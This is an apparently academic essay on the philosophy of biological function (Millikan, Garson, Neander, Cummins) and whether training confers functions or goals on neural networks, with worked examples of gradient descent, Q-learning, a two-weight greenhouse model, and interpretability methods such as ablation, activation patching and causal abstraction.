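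Millikan thinks we still need history if we define what a thing is supposed to do as whatever it would do under normal conditions. For a mouse, she thinks any sensible account of those conditions will mention the ones in which the dispositions of past mice helped them survive. If normal conditions were just the average ones, throwing all the other mice into outer space, where a mouse is mainly disposed to explode, would change what is normal for the mouse left behind.

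Philosophers disagree about how much of a trait's selection history determines its function. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that natural selection favoured for flight, yet nobody thinks flippers are for flying. Godfrey-Smith therefore counts as functions only the effects that have maintained a trait during recent selection. But selection requires variation, and a trait may have had no competing variants for a while. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Schwartz suggests that in such a period the trait keeps its function as long as it remains useful.

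A common objection is that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for in the seventeenth century, before anyone had heard of natural selection, so he can't have meant anything about selection. Millikan replies that she is saying what functions turned out to be, as chemists did when they said that water is H₂O, rather than analysing what people have in mind. Neander does defend conceptual analysis, but she analyses the concept that modern biologists use. On either view, Harvey could find out the heart's function without knowing what made it the function, just as someone who finds a corkscrew can work out what it is for without knowing its maker.

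### How an artefact inherits a function

Millikan's definition of proper function has two clauses. A thing has a *direct* proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function, and it exists partly because they did. It has a *derived* proper function if something else, with a function of its own, produced it as a means of performing that function. The second clause covers things like can openers, which natural selection did not produce directly.

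Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* uses two of Millikan's animal examples to show how something new can have a function. The first assumes that the pigment mechanism in a chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on, though Roloff allows that its real function may be social signalling. If the chameleon sits on a surface that no chameleon has sat on before, the mechanism's function is then to produce the matching pattern, even if no ancestor ever produced it. The pattern has the function of hiding the animal. In the second example, a bee finds nectar and performs a waggle dance, which bees use to direct one another to food. The dance may have the function of sending the others southeast, even if no bee has danced it before. It inherits only the functions that lie further along the same chain, such as getting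 the other bees to fly southeast and so bringing in nectar, and not any unrelated functions its producer may have.

Millikan treats human intentions in much the same way. The capacity to form intentions has a history in which intentions often enough led people to bring about what they intended. An intention to open cans therefore has the function of getting cans opened, and a device made to carry out that intention inherits the function. This is how her theory covers Sundback's first zipper. Millikan's own example is Christopher Robin's train brake, which he calls "a very good brake" even though "it hasn't worked yet."

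A mass-produced can opener probably has a direct function too, because manufacturers copy designs that have opened cans. Direct and derived functions can conflict. Garson cites Millikan's example of the words "pass the salt". Their direct function is to get a hearer to pass the salt, but a sarcastic speaker may give them a contrary derived function.

For Millikan, designers' intentions are a special case of selection. She agrees with the intentionalists that a brand-new artefact gets its function from its maker's intention. But she thinks the intention can confer a function only because it has a selected function itself. A bee's dance gets its function in the same way, though nobody supposes that the bee intends anything. If she is right, it doesn't follow from what functions are in general that an AI system's behaviour has a function only if its designers intended it, and defenders of that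 requirement would have to find something special about machines to support it.

This argument depends on Millikan's account of intentions, which is controversial. Critics have asked how selection could have prepared anyone to think about microwave ovens or democracy. Roloff answers that the mechanism for forming concepts may be like the chameleon's pigment mechanism, in that its function is to produce a concept of whatever the person has just come across. This answer is plausible but incomplete, because it leaves psychology the harder task of explaining how such a mechanism works.

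Garson has a different complaint, that it is cumbersome to deny direct functions to everything that isn't a copy and then grant some of those things lower-ranking functions. Roloff thinks that this misreads the theory. Saying that the mechanism's function is now to make the skin green only means that its function is to match the background and that the chameleon is on a leaf. Derived functions can only come from something that already has a function. If a chance mutation gives a single moth better camouflage, its new colouring has no function yet.

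### Selection without copying

Garson would rather drop the demand for copying. Neurons don't have offspring, but some of them outlast others because of what they do. An infant who learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a mild one will come to cry piercingly. Garson thinks that this is enough to create new functions. On his generalised theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce more than others in a population, or simply to persist longer. He argues for this mainly by parity. The older theory earned its place by explaining why traits exist and allowing them to malfunction, and his does both without an arbitrary restriction. (It also matters for anyone who wants to treat gradient descent as selection, since training adjusts one set of weights and needn't copy anything.)

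One consequence of Garson's theory is that a single trait can have conflicting functions. The brain's reward system evolved to make animals pursue things like food and sex, but in a cocaine user it may acquire the function of making the user pursue cocaine instead. Harriet Fagerberg counts this against the theory. Garson accepts that functions can conflict and points out that the older theory has the same consequence, because selection can favour a trait among individuals and oppose it among groups.

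The objection that has given Garson the most trouble is about rocks. On a beach, the soft rocks wear away and the hard ones remain, so hardness has made some rocks outlast others. But hardness isn't *for* resisting erosion, and a rock that wears away hasn't malfunctioned. Garson first replied that selection happens in populations, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that when one rock wears away it makes no difference to the next. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft. Garson answered that each member of a population has to affect many others, not just its neighbours. In response, Peter Schulte imagined a rockfall in which the rocks keep smashing into one another all the way down the mountain, and Brandon Conley imagined rocks in a rock tumbler.

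Pierrick Bourrat objected that the notion of a population was arbitrary. Biologists use several such notions, and some would speak of selection between two strains of bacteria that multiply at different rates in a test tube, even if neither strain affects the other. Bourrat also wondered why it would be so bad for rocks to have functions, if rather uninteresting ones.

Garson (2024) replies to all of this and changes the definition. He wants to exclude rocks because a definition of function should fit how biologists use the word, and they don't describe rocks as malfunctioning. He requires causal interaction because he thinks functions don't depend on anyone's interests. A researcher who studies "the wolf population of Idaho" has chosen where to draw the line, but which wolves affect which others doesn't depend on that choice. He concedes some vagueness about how much interaction is enough.

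The new definition draws most on Schulte's proposal that members of a population must compete. Two hungry mice that run for the same food pellet are competing, because whatever the faster one gains the other loses. A hard rock grinding a soft one is not competing with it, because the hard rock gains nothing and wears down a little. Garson thinks this is nearly right, but an animal that fouls a pool while drinking harms the others without competing with them, and animals that help each other reach the water also belong to one population. He therefore defines a population as a collection of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects because each one's use of common resources affects the others' ability to use them.

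This excludes the rock tumbler, because the rocks aren't using anything up. It may not exclude two other cases that Garson mentions as problems for the older theory. Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, and Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates ball bearings when they fall into certain gaps, which smooth ones do more often. Crystals that grow from the same solution draw on the same dissolved minerals, and a ball bearing in a gap may well keep another one out. This may also exclude a case Garson wants to include, since it isn't obvious what common resource two ways of crying use, unless it is opportunities to cry. Roloff, who doesn't reject the generalised theory, likewise expects the hardest part to be showing that this kind of learning acts on a definite population.

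### The swamp heart

Donald Davidson's Swampman, from 1987, is the best-known test of theories that rely on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by pure chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living man. Millikan had already discussed a similar case, in which your double appears beside you by cosmic accident. The double's heart pumps blood exactly as yours does, but it isn't a copy of any earlier heart in the sense her theory requires, and nothing with a function produced it. On her view, therefore, pumping blood isn't the heart's function, and it wouldn't be malfunctioning if it stopped.

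Many people find it absurd to say that the swamp double's heart has no function because it has no history of selection. If that heart began to fail, a doctor would say that something was wrong with it. On Robert Cummins's rival account, a part's function is its causal role in a larger system, so the heart has a function as soon as it starts pumping blood.

Millikan accepts that the swamp heart has no function and compares it to fool's gold. In the actual world, nothing nearly as complicated as a human body has ever appeared without a history of selection, so complicated and useful organisation is an excellent sign of function. But it is only a sign, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid. If litmus turned red in some unusual neutral liquid, we wouldn't conclude that the liquid was an acid. This is a fair answer if Millikan is giving a theory of what functions are in nature, but it won't satisfy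 anyone who expected the theory to match their judgement about every conceivable case.

The double's children are a harder case for the historical theory. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, distinguishes weak and strong versions of the theory. On the weak version, a trait has a function if it helped an organism's ancestors to reproduce and was passed on as a result. A child of the double would therefore have a heart with a function, although the parent's identical heart had none. The strong version also requires the trait to have been selected over rivals, which might take many generations in the double's family. Garson's theory would give functions to some of the double's own neurons much sooner, once they had outlasted others because of what they did.

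Millikan and the intentionalists also disagree about the double. Suppose it whittles a stick on its first morning to scratch its back. An intentionalist who thinks the double has intentions will say the stick is for scratching. Millikan can't say this, because a newly formed double has no intention with a selected function that the stick could inherit. The intentionalist's answer seems more natural here, if one accepts that the double has intentions.

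### Flies or small dark things

Even an ordinary history of selection can leave a trait's function unclear. Certain cells in a frog's visual system respond when something small and dark moves past, and the frog snaps at it. In a pond this usually gets the frog a fly, but in a laboratory the frog will also snap at a lead pellet. The cells' response to the pellet is an error if their function is to detect flies, but not if it is to detect small, dark, moving things.

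The history of selection doesn't obviously favour one description of a trait's function. Frogs whose detectors responded to small dark things left more offspring because those things were mostly flies. Jerry Fodor argued that if small dark things and flies went together throughout the frog's past, selection could not make detecting one rather than the other the real function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem that Fred Dretske raised about ocean bacteria. These bacteria contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and therefore down to the oxygen-free mud they need. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could say that the magnets failed to indicate where there is no oxygen, or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field.

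Millikan looks at what uses the detector's signal. The signal guides the tongue, and this helped feed the frog only when there was food in front of it, so firing at a pellet counts as an error. Neander looks at what the detector itself can respond to. A healthy detector fires at pellets, and she thinks physiologists have good reason to say that it is working properly when it does.

These answers conflict less than they seem to. The detector helps feed the frog by responding to small dark things, so one could say that both are its functions. The answers still differ on which failures count as the detector's. If damage stops it from firing at a passing fly, it is malfunctioning on either view, but when it fires at the pellet, only Millikan would say the signal is wrong.

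The builder of a mechanical flycatcher can say that the machine is for catching flies and that a pellet in its tray is a mistake, even if the machine can't tell the difference. This is an advantage for intentionalism, at least where the builder has thought about the matter. A builder who never considered pellets may have had no view about them. Millikan can't settle such cases just by appealing to the builder's intention, because on her theory the intention is about flies, and not small dark things, only if some history of selection makes it so.

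## Whether training a network gives its behaviour functions

A heart can get its function from a history of selection, without any designer. A trained network also has a history, and if it is the right kind, the network's behaviour could have functions whatever its designers intended.

In each training update, every weight changes by

Δw = −η × ∂L/∂w,

which is minus the step size η, or learning rate, times the slope of the loss. A weight stays put if the slope is zero. The final weights are therefore what they are because of how the weights affected the loss along the way. This suggests an argument:

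1. If a thing is there because selection favoured some past effect of it, that effect is its function.
2. Gradient descent changes or keeps a network's weights according to their effects on the loss.
3. Changing or keeping weights in this way is selection.
4. So the function of the weights, and of the behaviour they produce, is whatever they did that lowered the loss.

The first premise is the selected-effects theory, and the premise about gradient descent is roughly the update rule in words. It is harder to justify calling gradient descent a form of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as artificial selection, in which weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to be retained, just as traits that enhance fitness are more likely to persist.

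### Selection with one candidate

The word "retained" can describe two different processes. With w = 10, the one-weight credit scorer gives an output of 400, while the human score is 520. Someone could train it by trial and error, trying 9.5 and 10.5, getting scores of 380 and 420, and keeping 10.5 because 420 is closer to 520. That is easy to recognise as selection. Gradient descent instead calculates the slope of the loss at 10 and moves the weight straight to 10.96, without first testing that value or comparing it with an alternative. In natural selection, variants arise whether or not they are useful and then some do better than others, whereas each change in gradient descent is already directed at lowering the loss.

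Some changes in the brain raise the same issue. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, distinguishes neural selection, which favours some synapses over others, from neural construction, in which activity also shapes the formation of synapses but without selection. He argues that selection creates new functions in the brain and that construction does not do so in the same way. The distinction also helps him answer the complaint that all synapse formation can be described as selection at some level of abstraction. Calling gradient descent selection invites that complaint, because gradient descent adjusts each weight towards the size the task requires, which looks more like construction.

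One reply is that the variants exist before training begins. According to *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025), the random starting weights of a large network contain many weight patterns. Gradient descent amplifies the patterns that help reduce error and diminishes the others, so those that remain are functional. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) gives a similar account but concedes that the selection is highly directed.

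For this to work, useful patterns have to exist before training, and it is unclear how many do. The question came up in a forum discussion, *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, about the idea that a large network trains well because its random start happens to contain a good small network. One participant argued that gradient descent could only pick out a dog-recognising circuit if something like a neuron that responds to dogs were already there. The number of possible circuits is so vast that no network is large enough to contain most of them by luck. Another participant had pointed out that some subnetworks are already decent at a task before any training. Either way, initial variety can't be essential to gradient descent in general, because a very simple model can learn with all its weights starting at zero. (Deep networks do need a random start, since otherwise the neurons in a layer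 would all receive the same updates and stay identical.)

Another reply is that selection doesn't need rivals. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, requires only that a system's features vary randomly, that some states persist longer than others, and that each state persists about as long as the states just before it. He illustrates this with a single combination lock that has no offspring, adapted from examples by Richard Dawkins and Neander. The lock has 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, and the goal is to spell out a line from *Hamlet*. Guessing all 23 letters afresh every second would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, even a slow version of the search takes about ten minutes.

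Arthur includes neural networks among his examples. They fit the part about persistence quite well, because each update is proportional to the slope of the loss, so weights change quickly where the loss is steep and hardly move near a minimum. They fit the requirement of random variation less well. The order of the training examples is usually random, but given the examples, the update rule determines the change.

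Persistence alone is also too broad a criterion for function, as with the rocks on a beach. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its summed input is negative. If this happens on every training example, the slope is zero for all the neuron's weights, and the plain update rule never changes them again. Engineers call such a neuron dead. Its weights persist as well as any in the network, but it contributes nothing. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that increases the persistence of a state, so a dead neuron's weights would seem to qualify. Arthur offers this as a theory of adaptation, and it would need something more to be a theory of function.

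*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes an account by Nicholas Shea that adds roughly what is missing. Shea lists processes that can make a feature persist, or "stabilise" it, because of its effects, rather than looking for a single definition that covers every function. He includes learning from feedback alongside natural selection. If feedback has stabilised a feature, its function is to produce the effects that led to the good feedback. This account doesn't require the feature to have had rivals, and it excludes the dead neuron, which persists because it has no effects.

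Shea puts learning on the list because learning and natural selection both build complex systems that can bring about results robustly, often by using representations. This is a reply to the complaint that he has simply added it. Butlin adds that learning from feedback can produce complex, cumulative adaptations. A leaking hose doesn't do any of this, even though the leak persists because of its effects.

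This seems to be the best version of the argument, and it makes the dispute over the word "selection" less important. Like the selected-effects theory, an explanation based on feedback accounts for why a thing is there and allows that it can fail to perform its function. Someone who thinks selection requires competing variants can reserve the word for those cases, but would still need to explain why competition matters to function.

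Butlin also remarks that learning processes have functions of their own, which come from natural selection or from their designers. A defender of the designer requirement could argue that engineers use gradient descent to reduce the loss, so any function it confers could count as derived from their intention. But that intention is very general, and a network can reduce the loss in ways that the engineers never thought of and would have rejected if they had.

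### Functions without goals

Butlin considers two common kinds of training. He thinks both give functions to parts of a network, but only one gives the whole system goals. Something can have a function without having a goal, as a heart has the function of pumping blood but doesn't pursue anything.

In supervised learning, each training example comes with the correct output. Butlin's example is AlexNet, an image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity inside it may come to accompany pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, updates tend to preserve the weights through which the pattern leads to the output "panda". AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures, but it has no goal, because its answers don't affect which picture it gets next.

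In reinforcement learning, the system gets a reward, which is a number, and nobody tells it which output would have been correct. Its outputs also affect what it encounters next. Butlin's example here is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

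R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a game gives 10 points for opening a chest and none for picking up the key. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity the system makes the whole adjustment at once. The first time it opens the chest, its estimate for doing so rises to 10. The next time it picks up the key, the reward is still zero, but the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Its estimate for picking up the key is now 9, which is higher than the 1 point it would get for taking a coin that ends the game.

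The system therefore learns to pick up keys because of what keys lead to. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. He thinks that a system is an agent if it has learned to produce outputs through a process with this sensitivity, and that its goals come from the same process.

On this view, two systems could behave identically and differ in whether they have goals. An engineer could use supervised learning to train a second network to copy every move that DQN would make. Butlin says that the copy isn't an agent, because its training compared its moves with DQN's and took no account of where the moves led. DQN remains an agent even if the engineer stops its learning. Butlin accepts that this makes agency depend heavily on a system's past, and he thinks that a Swampman wouldn't immediately be an agent.

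Butlin argues that a language model trained only to predict the next word has no goals. Its predictions during training don't affect which text comes next, so it can't learn to choose them for their effects on later text. Fine-tuning on people's preferences is harder to classify. If a chatbot's whole answer counts as one output, and the next question doesn't depend on it, training resembles a "bandit problem", in which a system must find which of several slot machines pays best. Butlin thinks systems that solve such problems generally aren't agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face. But if each word counts as an output, each one changes the text that the model continues, and training on the finished answer's score can reinforce early words for what they led to. Training a model to carry out long tasks with software tools is a clearer case, since each command can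 change what the model reads next.

People supply the labels in supervised learning and usually set up the rewards in reinforcement learning. But an update depends on the label or reward the system receives, even if someone set it up badly, so the resulting function or goal need not be the one they wanted.

### True answers and approved answers

If training does confer functions, we still need to know which ones. When a chatbot names Canberra as the capital of Australia, its function might be to give true answers, to continue a text plausibly, or to say what raters approve of. The same answer does all three if the raters know that Canberra is the capital.

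In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some states inside language models have functions that involve the world outside language. The paper circulated from 2023 and appeared in its final form in 2026. Steve Harnad had asked how the symbols in older AI systems could mean anything without people to interpret them. The paper updates this question for language models, which process vectors, or long lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether those vectors can be about dogs or elections if the model has been trained only on text.

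They set two conditions. A state of the model must carry information about something in the world, and a selection process such as learning or training must have favoured the state because carrying that information helped. They think text can satisfy the first condition, because its writers live in the world and describe what they find there. The chain from the world to the model is long, but people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and diagrams.

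Their main argument that the selection condition is met is based on fine-tuning. Developers train chatbots to be factually accurate as well as helpful and harmless, and an answer's accuracy depends on how the world is. States that help the model produce true answers persist through this training because they carry relevant information. A model that misstates the capital of Australia would then be failing by a standard that comes from its own history.

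They are more tentative about next-word prediction alone, which they think is most likely to be enough in domains with strict rules. A model that only learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces, because tracking them helps it predict the next move. Researchers have found such states in models trained on board games, and the states affect the models' outputs.

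This view implies that cameras and robot bodies matter less than one might expect. A language model that turns spoken commands into instructions for a robot gains no new connection to the world if nobody trained it on whether the robot succeeded. More recent systems learn from combinations of images, language and records of a robot's movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training favours some of these systems' internal states because they help choose actions that work.

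Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023) grants that training is genuine selection but denies that it selects for contact with the world. A frog whose detector responds to shadows goes hungry, so frogs' own encounters with flies determine which detectors survive. A language model gets its feedback on text. Next-word prediction favours states that capture regularities in text, and preference training favours answers that human raters approve of. A rater who has dealt with the world compares an answer with what she believes, but the model receives only her verdict, as a number. In Cojocariu's phrase, the model "borrows its world-connection from human raters".

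He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. For the settlers, "outside" soon means a lethal near-vacuum, and "heavy" means something different under weaker gravity. The model will keep recommending stepping outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on text the settlers have written.

The Mars case is less damaging than it looks, because evolved traits also lag behind changes in their surroundings. The frog in the laboratory still snaps at pellets, and Millikan counts this as an error. Cojocariu can reply that a fly in front of the frog controls what the detector does at that moment, whereas nothing on Mars controls the model except through text. This difference is real, but it concerns how the model gets its information, and a system can surely have the function of getting something right even if all its information is second-hand.

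The point about raters is stronger, because training rewards true answers only as far as raters can recognise them. If a rater doesn't know the answer and prefers a convincing falsehood, the update makes convincing falsehoods more likely. So the training history supports "gives answers that raters approve of" better than "gives true answers" where raters are often wrong, and supports both equally where they are always right. Automated tests of code that a model writes can avoid this problem.

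Both sides in this dispute can say that training selects for something without appealing to the intentions of the company that built the chatbot. But those intentions might still be needed to decide between two descriptions that fit the training equally well.

### Two weights and one history

The problem is easier to see in a model small enough to work through by hand, such as one with two weights that computes w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Its makers want it to output the temperature in a greenhouse, x₁. It also receives the temperature in the shed next door, x₂, and the two were equal on every day in the training data. The target is x₁, and the loss is the squared error.

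If x is the temperature that the two buildings share, the loss is

L = (w₁x + w₂x − x)² = x²(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

The slope of the loss is 2x²(w₁ + w₂ − 1) for both weights, so every update changes both by the same amount. If both start at zero, with x = 1 on each training day and a learning rate of 0.1, the slope is at first −2 and each weight rises to 0.2. The slope is then −1.2, and each weight rises to 0.32. The next update takes them to 0.392, and they continue towards 0.5, where their sum is 1 and the loss is zero.

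One day, the greenhouse is at 2 degrees and the shed is at 0. The model outputs 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, but its makers wanted 2.

Nothing in the updates favoured x₁ over x₂, even though it seems natural to say that the model got that day's answer wrong. If the makers had wanted the temperature in the shed, the data and updates would have been exactly the same, and the right answer would have been 0. Different starting weights could have given x₁ more influence. Training never changes the difference between the weights, so if they had started at 0.8 and 0, they would have ended at 0.9 and 0.1, and the model would have output 1.8. But x₁'s extra influence would have come only from the starting values, since training would have done no more for x₁ than for x₂.

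This is the problem about flies and small dark things, which Cappelen and Dever also mention when introducing such theories. The answers that Millikan and Neander gave for the frog don't pick out the greenhouse. Millikan looks at what uses the signal, but during training only the loss calculation uses the model's output, and it gives the same result whether the output is meant to match the greenhouse or the shed. On Neander's approach, the model seems to be working properly, since it responds to the average of the two temperatures and 1 is the correct average.

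A defender of selected functions might point out that if the target numbers came from a thermometer in the greenhouse, that is a fact about the training history and doesn't depend on what anybody wanted. But suppose a clerk copied the shed's column into the target column by mistake. The numbers and the trained model are the same. The makers would still say that the model should have output 2, and most people would agree, given what the model is for. The makers' purpose makes 2 the right answer here.

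The example doesn't show that training history never settles the matter. If the training data had included enough days on which the temperatures differed, gradient descent would have moved the weights towards 1 and 0, and the history would have favoured x₁. In real data, two features rarely match perfectly, but they may match closely enough that training hardly distinguishes them. (*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) doubts more generally that training history is the right place to look for the functions of a network's parts.)

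### Changing the history

So far, we have assumed that we know which effects led training to produce a component. In a real network, researchers have to find this out, and they can't infer it just from the component's usefulness in the finished model. Naomi Saphra (2023), in *Interpretability Creationism*, compares researchers who study only finished models with biologists who try to explain organisms without evolution. A structure might be left over from early training, as the selectivity of single neurons turned out to be.

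Interfering with a component's formation gives better evidence than watching it form, which in turn gives better evidence than finding it at the end of training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) interfered with the formation of components in language models that learn to fill in missing words. Such models contain attention heads, which determine which other words the model draws on when it processes a given word. Some heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues found that this specialisation appeared abruptly, during a short period of training in which the loss also fell steeply. The models' grammatical abilities improved afterwards.

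The order of events suggests that the specialised heads led to the abilities, but something else could have produced both. So Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised this kind of attention. The penalised models failed to develop their usual grammatical abilities. Models penalised only briefly, however, ended up better than models that were never penalised. Chen and colleagues concluded that grammatical attention is necessary for the abilities but also competes with other useful traits during training.

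This supports the claim that these heads have a selected function, because it suggests they affected what the model could do while training was still shaping them. It doesn't quite show that they formed *because* they contributed to grammar, since a penalty changes the objective and therefore the pressures on the model throughout training. The benefit of brief suppression is also evidence against assuming that training always finds the best arrangement, since a component can form early because it helps at the time and later get in the way of something better.

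Later studies looked at other components, including induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to come next. In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, Singh and colleagues (2024) held chosen activations fixed throughout training and traced the sudden appearance of these heads to three smaller circuits that have to work together. This explains how the heads form in more detail than a before-and-after comparison could.

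A component's role can also change during training. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied heads that encode a task from a few examples in the prompt, which helps the model perform it. Many of these heads had started out as induction heads, which copy text from earlier in the prompt. They are a little like a penguin's flippers, which descend from wings. If function depends on recent selection, as Godfrey-Smith thinks, these heads are for encoding the task, even though they exist partly because they copied text.

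Some evidence also points to competition inside a single network, which bears on the complaint that gradient descent has no rivals to choose between. Even the two weights in the greenhouse model limit each other. Without w₂, w₁ would have reached 1, but because w₂ removes half the error, w₁ stops at 0.5. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found something similar on a larger scale. Their networks first learned to solve a task by using examples in the prompt, but with longer training they shifted to a strategy that relied more on what the weights had stored. The two strategies competed, but they also shared parts, and in this set-up the first could emerge quickly only because the second was slowly developing at the same time.

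So variants of a kind can compete within one network, although they aren't separate individuals like zebras. Training therefore resembles natural selection more closely for strategies than for single weights. But functions are also harder to assign to parts that two strategies share, since such a part may have formed mainly because it contributed to one or the other.

Interventions are also limited when two effects always occurred together in training. Someone who wants to know what the greenhouse model's first weight is for could train a new model on days when the two temperatures differ. That weight would approach 1, and the weight for the shed would approach 0. This would show that gradient descent can select for tracking the greenhouse when the temperatures differ in the training data. But the original model never had such data, so the result doesn't show that its first weight was selected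 for tracking the greenhouse.

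## Functions as contributions to what the whole system does

The greenhouse model's training doesn't settle which building its first weight is for, but we can more easily find out what the weight does in the finished model by setting it to zero. When both buildings are at 20 degrees, the model normally outputs 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With the first weight set to zero, it outputs 10. So the weight supplies half of this output, regardless of how it got its value or what the makers wanted.

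A contribution like this is a causal-role function. The classic account is *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975). Cummins thought that a thing's function explains why it is there only if the thing is an artefact, though most philosophers at the time assumed that this held generally. The pointer of a sundial, for example, is there because somebody expected its shadow to tell the time. But suppose the pointer is a lump of stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and local people have told the time by it ever since. Its function is still to cast a shadow that shows the time, but that doesn't explain why it is there.

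Cummins didn't think natural selection allows a structure's function to explain why the structure exists. Many single-celled organisms in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that expels excess water. Some of their relatives in the sea have one too, although their problem is losing water. The vacuole is probably there for the same reason in both, so Cummins concluded that what it does can't be the reason. In his view, selection weeds out organisms with bad genetic plans but has no effect on what a plan specifies. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* disputes this and argues that functions can help explain why evolved structures exist. Cummins thought that a function instead explains how a larger system manages to do something.

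### Cummins's definition

A part x of a system s has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to do G, if and only if:

- x is capable of doing F in s; and
- A appropriately and adequately accounts for the system's capacity to do G, and it does so partly by appealing to x's capacity to do F.

For the heart, G is carrying food, oxygen and waste around the body, and F is pumping. An analysis breaks a capacity into simpler ones and shows how the parts produce it by exercising those simpler capacities in an organised way, as in a flow chart. Cummins's clearest example is an assembly line. Each worker can do many things, but a worker's function on the line is whichever of these we cite to explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes two products, a worker may have a different function for each.

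Under this definition, a system as a whole has a function only if it is part of something bigger. A chatbot, for example, could have a causal-role function in an insurer's claims department, but not by itself.

Cummins deliberately set designers' and users' intentions aside, though he granted that people often identify a thing's function with what somebody designed it to do, even if the thing can't do it. His reasons were that brains have no designers and that in some other systems, such as social institutions and "complex computers", he thought the intended function might well differ from the real one. A part of a network can therefore have a causal-role function that nobody intended, and anyone who claims that functions depend on designers' intentions must mean another kind of function.

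### Removing and swapping activations

Researchers who study the mechanisms inside trained networks mostly look for functions in Cummins's sense. They choose a behaviour, interfere with one part of the model, and describe that part's function by how the behaviour changes. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers often infer a component's role this way.

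The simplest method is ablation, which removes a component's contribution:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record how probable it makes the answer of interest.
2. Run it again on the same prompt, but hold the component's activation (the number it produces) at a fixed value, such as zero, whatever the earlier layers feed into it.
3. Compare the two results.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, provides an example of such comparisons. It examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Because a single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the neurons' work using 30 million "features". Few of these features are active at once, and many match a recognisable concept. The researchers traced how the features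 affected one another to form hypotheses about the original model, then tested these by intervening in that model.

In one example, Claude answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues then pushed groups of features below zero, which is more drastic than removing them. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

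Activation patching replaces an activation instead of removing it. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves a component's activation, and substitutes it for the same component's activation while the model processes a second prompt. If the output changes to what the first prompt called for, the component probably carries the information that differs between the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that such swaps use only values the model produces on actual inputs. Setting an activation to zero may put the network into a state it would never otherwise be in.

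Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with the Dallas prompt. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Relative to this analysis, the function of the Texas features is to pass on which state Dallas is in. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the Texas features aren't the only route to the answer.

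### Matching a network to an algorithm

An analysis usually has several steps, and it could be right about one and wrong about how they fit together. Causal abstraction tests the whole analysis. A researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a set of variables with rules connecting them, and says which components of the network correspond to each variable. The researcher then changes some of those components, makes the corresponding change to the algorithm, and checks that the results agree. In symbols, the condition is

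τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, ω finds the change to the algorithm that corresponds to a change in the network, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms. The equation has to hold for every change in the set that the researcher allows.

Geiger and colleagues analyse a small network that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether the results of those two checks match. In the network, one neuron subtracts the second input from the first, another subtracts the first from the second, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. Both neurons output 0 if the two inputs match, and one of them outputs 1 if they differ. The pair can therefore represent the result of the first check, because their outputs are equal only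 when the inputs match.

Suppose the inputs are 0, 0, 1, 0. The first two match and the last two don't, so the final answer is no. A researcher then takes the activations of the first pair of neurons from a run whose inputs began 1, 0 and patches them in. In the algorithm, this changes the first answer from yes to no. Both answers are now no, so they match, and the final answer should change to yes. The network's output also changes from no to yes.

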